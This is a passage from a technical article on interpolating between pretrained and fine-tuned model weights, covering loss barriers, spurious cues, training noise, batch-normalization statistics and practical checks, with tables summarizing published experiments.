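The results on language are harder to judge. After fine-tuning on English mathematics problems, a small Qwen3 model's average accuracy on problems in eight languages fell from 32.6% to 30.6%, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8%. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues didn't report plain interpolation for this test.

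### One coefficient for each tensor

In *AlphaWiSE*, Jain, Hu and colleagues (2026) returned to fitting coefficients on data. They took a model that matches sounds, pictures and text and trained it on eight groups of sound classes in turn, which tends to make it forget the earlier groups. They then mixed two fine-tuned versions, one from ordinary training and one from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier groups.

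AlphaWiSE fits one coefficient for each of the network's 499 tensors, the separately stored blocks of weights. It fits them on 840 stored examples from earlier groups and a small sample from the current group. Fitting takes 1.84 GPU hours, about 14% of the time for an ordinary training run.

Jain and colleagues also varied the number of coefficients. The table gives the percentage of sounds for which the model ranked the correct text first, and the loss on the fitting data after the last group.

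| Coefficients | Number | First choice right | Fitting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC model alone | 0 | 29.0 | 0.69 |
| Equal mix | 0 | 22.7 | 3.66 |
| One for the whole network | 1 | 23.3 | 3.49 |
| One per type of tensor | 6 | 23.1 | 3.11 |
| One per layer | 40 | 30.8 | 0.89 |
| One per tensor | 499 | 30.4 | 0.93 |
| One per weight | 180 million | 30.1 | 0.49 |

AlphaWiSE beats the equal mix by 7.6 points, but the equal mix is a weak baseline because there is usually a loss barrier between these two models. It beats the best single coefficient in a sweep by 1.4 points, and that coefficient was 0, which gives the EWC model. Forty coefficients worked as well as 499, while a coefficient for every weight gave the lowest fitting loss but slightly lower accuracy, a sign of overfitting. For matching pictures with text, the equal mix (23.3%) was slightly better than AlphaWiSE (23.0%).

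Fisher merging did worse than the equal mix on sounds, at 17.2%, and better on pictures, at 26.3%. On two image benchmarks without sound, AlphaWiSE beat the equal mix by less than half a point. All these tests measure forgetting across training stages and involve no pretrained endpoint, so they are only indirect evidence about WiSE-FT.

### A search with a little target data

In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (October 2026), Buades and Lisani went back to using the same proportions in every layer and spent a small amount of labelled data from the shifted distribution instead. Their search starts with two fine-tuned CLIP models and the average of the two:

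1. Move each of the three towards the pretrained model or away from it, in steps of 20% up to 80%, and keep any move that raises accuracy on the labelled sample.
2. Average the three results to get a fourth candidate.
3. Try moves of 1 to 4% from each of the four, and keep the best model found.

This requires testing about 60 sets of weights but no training. The labelled sample was 20% of one shifted test set, which is 1,500 images for ImageNet-A, and the other 80% was used for the final test. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy across ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

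| Model | ImageNet | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two fine-tuned models | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Average of the two | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| Search guided by ImageNet | 79.5 | 47.5 |
| Search guided by ImageNet-A | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Search guided by ImageNet-R | 71.3 | 51.4 |
| Search guided by ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2 | 51.9 |

When the search had only ImageNet data, Model Stock beat it on both measures without using any data to set its ratios. This is modest evidence for separate coefficients in each layer. With data from any of the three shifts, the search gained about 3 points over Model Stock under shift but lost 2.5 to 8.4 points on ImageNet. A sample from one shift also helped on the other two. For example, sketches helped in choosing a model to classify difficult photographs.

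Buades and Lisani did not give the rival methods the shifted sample. The most useful comparison would be an ordinary sweep of α between the pretrained model and the average of the two fine-tuned ones, using the same 1,500 images. The first step of the search already contains most of that sweep, so much of the search's gain may come simply from choosing α on the shifted sample.

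## When interpolation stops working

Mixing two models can fail to help for two reasons. There may be a loss barrier on the line between their weights, so that mixes from the middle perform badly. Or error may fall steadily from the worse model to the better one, so that no mix beats the better model. Suppose a pretrained model gets 30% of a task's examples wrong and its fine-tuned copy gets 10% wrong. An equal mix with a 60% error rate points to a barrier. If the mix has a 20% error rate, there is no barrier, but the fine-tuned model is still the better choice.

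Removing a barrier usually requires training one of the models differently. If there is no barrier but interpolation still doesn't improve on the two models, the developer can keep the better one.

### Noise in training

High learning rates are a well-documented cause of barriers after fine-tuning. In the soup experiments, barriers between fine-tuned CLIP models were common at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above. However, the lowest learning rate isn't the best for merging.

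Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, measured how much more accurate a merged network is than the networks that went into it. They found that the gain depends on how random the training path is, which they summarize as the effective noise scale:

η / (B(1 − μ))

Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and μ is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next. With μ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128 give a noise scale of 0.0078, as do a learning rate of 0.0125 and a batch size of 16.

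In one experiment, pairs of ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-100, with the two networks in each pair sharing their early training. As the noise scale increased, the gain from merging rose to a peak and then fell. The learning rate alone showed no such pattern. Raising it reduced the gain with batches of 16 but increased it with batches of 128 or 256.

The gain from merging depended on more than the accuracy of the separate networks. They were about 75% accurate at learning rates of both 0.01 and 0.2, but merging them added a median of 0.2 points at the lower rate and 1.2 points at the higher one. The two networks' features also became less alike as the noise increased. Networks trained with little noise are probably so similar that they have few different errors to cancel, while too much noise leaves them where averaging their weights no longer works.

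Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on the FMoW satellite images and merged copies that differed only in their random seed. The gain from merging was four times as large at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ as at 10⁻⁶. However, the separate models were worst at 10⁻⁴, and the best merged models used 3 × 10⁻⁵, WiSE-FT's default learning rate. A large gain from merging can therefore just mean that the separate models were poor.

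Merging also worked less well when the models had been trained at different learning rates. When Zhang and colleagues merged CLIP models fine-tuned on two different tasks, those trained at 10⁻⁴ were the least compatible with models trained at other rates. This is a risk for model soups made from a hyperparameter search, which usually covers a wide range of rates. These experiments all merge two trained copies, so they provide less evidence about interpolating between a pretrained model and its own fine-tuned copy.

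### Very long pretraining

Fine-tuning may damage some pretrained models more than others. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

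These checkpoints came from one run whose learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of pretraining. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate both did more harm to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a lower rate reduced the harm but could also leave the model worse at the new task. Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in OLMo-7B, a larger model, with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

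It isn't clear what this means for interpolation. Smaller changes to the weights did less harm, so moving partway back to θ0 should recover some of what fine-tuning destroyed. But a network that is more sensitive to small changes may also be further from linear in its weights, which would make barriers more likely.

### Text models that settle in separate groups

A barrier can appear even when two models start from the same pretrained weights and are fine-tuned with the same settings. As described earlier, Qin and colleagues found that copies of T5 fine-tuned on the same data in a different order were well connected. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested far more pairs in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* and found exceptions.

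Juneja and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuning runs differed only in the order of the data and the random initial weights of the new last layer. To see how each copy solved the task, they used sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning. "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that only compares the words will conclude that it does.

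They took the five copies that did best on these misleading pairs and the five that did worst, and interpolated between them in steps of 0.1. On ordinary MNLI examples, the loss rose between a good copy and a bad one, but not between two good copies or two bad ones.

They then measured the highest barrier on any part of the line between each pair of the 100 copies and used these values to group the copies. Twelve copies formed a separate group. They repeated the analysis for QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and CoLA, where it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The table gives average scores, with MNLI in percent accuracy. QQP uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed and false matches. CoLA uses the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100 and guessing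 scores about 0.

| Task | Test data | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| MNLI | Misleading word overlap | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | Ordinary | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP | Reordered words | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| CoLA | Sentences from other sources | 53.7 | 57.6 |

On MNLI, the two groups' accuracy differs by half a point on ordinary examples and by 20 points on the misleading ones. The smaller group seems to ignore word order. The larger group relies more on grammar, but it also uses other shortcuts and still gets most of the misleading pairs wrong.

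The other tasks provide weaker evidence. The QQP groups differ by only 1.2 points on reordered questions, and the smaller CoLA group contains only one of the 48 models. That model did better than the rest on new sentences, so an isolated model isn't necessarily worse.

If 12 of 100 copies are in a separate group, a random pair has a 21% chance of including one copy from each group. An experiment with only a few pairs could easily miss the barrier, which may be why Qin and colleagues' results look more favourable. They also used different models and tasks.

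Differences in neuron order probably don't explain these barriers, because the reordering method that Juneja and colleagues tried found nothing to reorder. More training didn't reliably remove the barriers. On QQP, copies near the boundary tended to drift into the larger group, but those well inside the smaller group moved further into it. Fitting the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network made the barriers much smaller. The grouping was unclear in RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer, so the result may not apply to stronger language models.

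Models with different strategies should be the most useful ones to combine in a soup, but in this case their weights can't be averaged. An ensemble of their outputs would still work.

### Barriers and the cues a model uses

Juneja and colleagues found their groups after training. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, planted a spurious feature to control which cue a model learned. They added a colored box 3 pixels wide to CIFAR-10 images, and its position depended on the class. A network could then recognise a plane by its shape or by the position of the box. The researchers trained networks on these images, fine-tuned them on images without boxes for 100 epochs, and measured accuracy along the line between the two sets of weights.

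With a low or medium learning rate, there was no barrier on images with boxes, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box. With a high learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. A barrier appeared even at a low learning rate if every training image had contained a box that identified the class. In that case the original network had learned nothing useful about the objects, so fine-tuning had to learn a new way to classify them.

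Ordinary accuracy may not show that a model still relies on a cue. In another test, Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images, 60% of which contained boxes, and then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without them. The table gives percent accuracy. In the last column, each image shows an object from a random class, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the class indicated by the box.

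| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random object, answer given by box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

Both ordinary methods look fine on images without boxes, but when a box is present, the networks mostly follow it and ignore the object. The 8.8% in the last row is about the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give, so that network has stopped using the box.

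The method in the last row deliberately creates a barrier. During fine-tuning, it raises the loss on images with boxes towards a fixed limit at random points on the line back to the original weights. It also pulls together the network's average features for images of the same class with and without boxes. Both parts were necessary, since a barrier makes the new network different from the old one but doesn't determine which cue it uses instead.

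Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, even after reordering their neurons, the networks must rely on different cues. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. A smooth line, however, is no evidence that two models work in the same way. In the tortoise example from the first section, the line between the models is smooth because the score is a weighted sum, even though one model uses only the shell and the other also uses the background.

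Interpolation can't be expected to remove a shortcut that both models share, as explained earlier. These results suggest that interpolation is also a poor choice when fine-tuning has removed a cue the pretrained model relied on. Mixing in the old weights risks bringing the cue back or running into the barrier, so the unmixed fine-tuned model is the better choice.

A related question for AI safety is whether interpolation could remove a goal that a system has learned wrongly. The experiments described here don't answer it. Lubana and colleagues' planted boxes are only a distant analogy, because an image classifier doesn't plan or act. None of the experiments involves fine-tuning an agent or a language model until it pursues the wrong goal, interpolating between its weights and the original's, and then testing the result in situations where the right and wrong goals call for different actions.

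### Smooth lines with little to gain

One example from speech recognition has no apparent barrier. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 on 875 hours of Turkish speech, and tested mixes with α from 0.3 to 0.7. The tests measured word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words.

One test used held-out clips from a source that had also supplied training data. The original model had an error rate of 20.3% on these clips, and the fine-tuned model had 17.1%. The interpolated models' error rate rose steadily as their weights moved towards the original model's, so the fine-tuned model was the best choice.

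The other test was FLEURS, a set of read sentences that were not in the training data, although its development set was used to decide when to stop training. The original model scored 8.26%, the fine-tuned model 8.34% and the mix with α = 0.7 8.32%. That mix was the best one on clips from the training source, where a high α worked better, so a different mix might have done better on FLEURS. But fine-tuning had hardly changed accuracy on FLEURS, so there was little to recover. Fine-tuning also covered less than a third of one pass through the data, so the two models probably made mostly the same mistakes.

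Averaging three checkpoints from the fine-tuning run worked slightly better, with error rates of 17.0% and 8.16%. The 0.10-point lead over the original on FLEURS could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.20 to +0.40).

An earlier attempt by Gündüz failed for a different reason. It averaged two fine-tuned copies of a smaller Whisper model, one of which was fine-tuned from the other, and left out the original model. Both copies had lost the same robustness, which the original still had. On FLEURS recordings with various kinds of noise and compression, the original had an error rate of 10.9%, the two copies 13.1% and 13.5%, and the averaged model 13.1%.

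Interpolation also gave disappointing results for reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Small values of α did harm, though α = 0.75 helped somewhat in one setting. The table compares the α = 0.75 mix with other ways of preserving the pretrained model. Each figure is the number of points by which a Llama model was more accurate than the weaker model whose judgments it had learned from. The training data came from HelpSteer3, and the other two datasets test the models under distribution shift.

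| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.75 | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on distance from the pretrained weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Penalty on changes to internal signals | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, interpolation gained 2.7 points on Anthropic Helpful and lost 0.3 on the original preferences, which is a reasonable trade. But the penalty on distance did better on all three datasets, the reverse of what Wortsman and colleagues found for CLIP. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one training set, so it doesn't show that penalties are generally better for reward models, only that the CLIP ranking can't be assumed to hold for other models.

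### Output layers and normalization statistics

Some failures come from parts of the network that the developer didn't or couldn't interpolate. Turning a language model into a reward model requires replacing its word predictions with a new output layer that gives a single score. The pretrained model has no trained version of that layer, which may be why small values of α worked badly for the reward models.

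Object detectors have the same problem when the list of classes changes. Bui and colleagues kept the new class-predicting weights at their fine-tuned values and mixed the rest. A YOLOX detector's accuracy in one of the narrow domains was 80.7 before mixing, 80.0 with α = 0.75, 66.6 with α = 0.5, and 24.2 with α = 0.25. The class predictor was trained on the fine-tuned network's features, and a small α makes the features it receives much closer to the pretrained network's.

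WiSE-FT's caption-based last layer avoids this problem. For models without a text encoder, developers can fit a new last layer to the pretrained features before fine-tuning the rest.

Batch normalization can cause a less visible mismatch. It rescales activations using running estimates of their mean and variance, which the network stores during training. These estimates are not trained weights, so code that loops over only the trainable weights leaves them out.

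Suppose a signal averages 2 in the pretrained network and 6 in the fine-tuned one, and that it averages 4, with a standard deviation of 1, in a network made by averaging their weights equally. If the averaged network keeps the fine-tuned network's stored mean, it subtracts 6 from the signal, which then averages −2. If the signal is normally distributed, about 98% of its values are then negative, and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero discards them.

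Bui and colleagues measured the effect of mixing YOLOX's stored statistics as well as its weights. With α = 0.75, this accounted for about 35% of the recovered coverage in one domain and 55% in the other. Coverage here is the share of objects outside the new class list that the detector still boxes. Mixing the statistics also raised accuracy in the narrow domains by 0.8 to 0.95 points compared with mixing only the weights.

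SWA addresses this by recomputing the statistics on the training data after averaging. For the detectors, recomputing gave about the same accuracy in the narrow domains as mixing the statistics, but coverage was 2.2 to 3.5 points lower at the looser of two standards for a correct box. The recomputed statistics describe only the narrow domain's images, so they lose information from pretraining. Copying the pretrained statistics unchanged recovered most of the coverage but lowered accuracy in the narrow domain by 14.5 points. These comparisons cover one detector design, two domains and five random seeds.

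The WiSE-FT code shown earlier mixes the running statistics automatically, because PyTorch saves them alongside the weights. Standard vision transformers such as CLIP's ViT models don't have this issue, because they normalize each input separately and store no running statistics.

### Checks before using a mix

Most of these failures are easy to detect if the developer looks for them before choosing α:

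1. Run the merging code at α = 0 and α = 1 and compare the outputs with those of the two original models. A mismatch at α = 0 can reveal statistics that the code left unmixed. If the output layer is new, the match at α = 0 won't be exact, and the developer should check separately whether that layer works with the pretrained features.
2. Measure error at steps of about 0.1 in α, on both reference data and any shifted data available. If error rises well above the sloping line between the two ends, fine-tuning again with a lower learning rate, or fitting the last layer first, is more promising than searching for a better α. In a soup, test pairs of models as well, since one incompatible model can spoil the average.
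3. Include the original model and at least one simple alternative, such as early stopping or a penalty on distance, in the final comparison. Otherwise a mix can look successful only because the fine-tuned model was poor.
4. Use at least one test set from a source that supplied no training data. On clips from one of his training sources, Gündüz's most varied early model had an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for the Whisper model it came from. On the noisy and compressed FLEURS recordings, which another team had prepared, the order reversed, with 12.2% for the fine-tuned model and 10.9% for the original.
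5. Change a suspected cue while leaving everything else alone. For the tortoise classifier, this means pasting the same tortoise onto land and onto sea. If the answer changes with the background, the mix still relies on it, however high its average accuracy.
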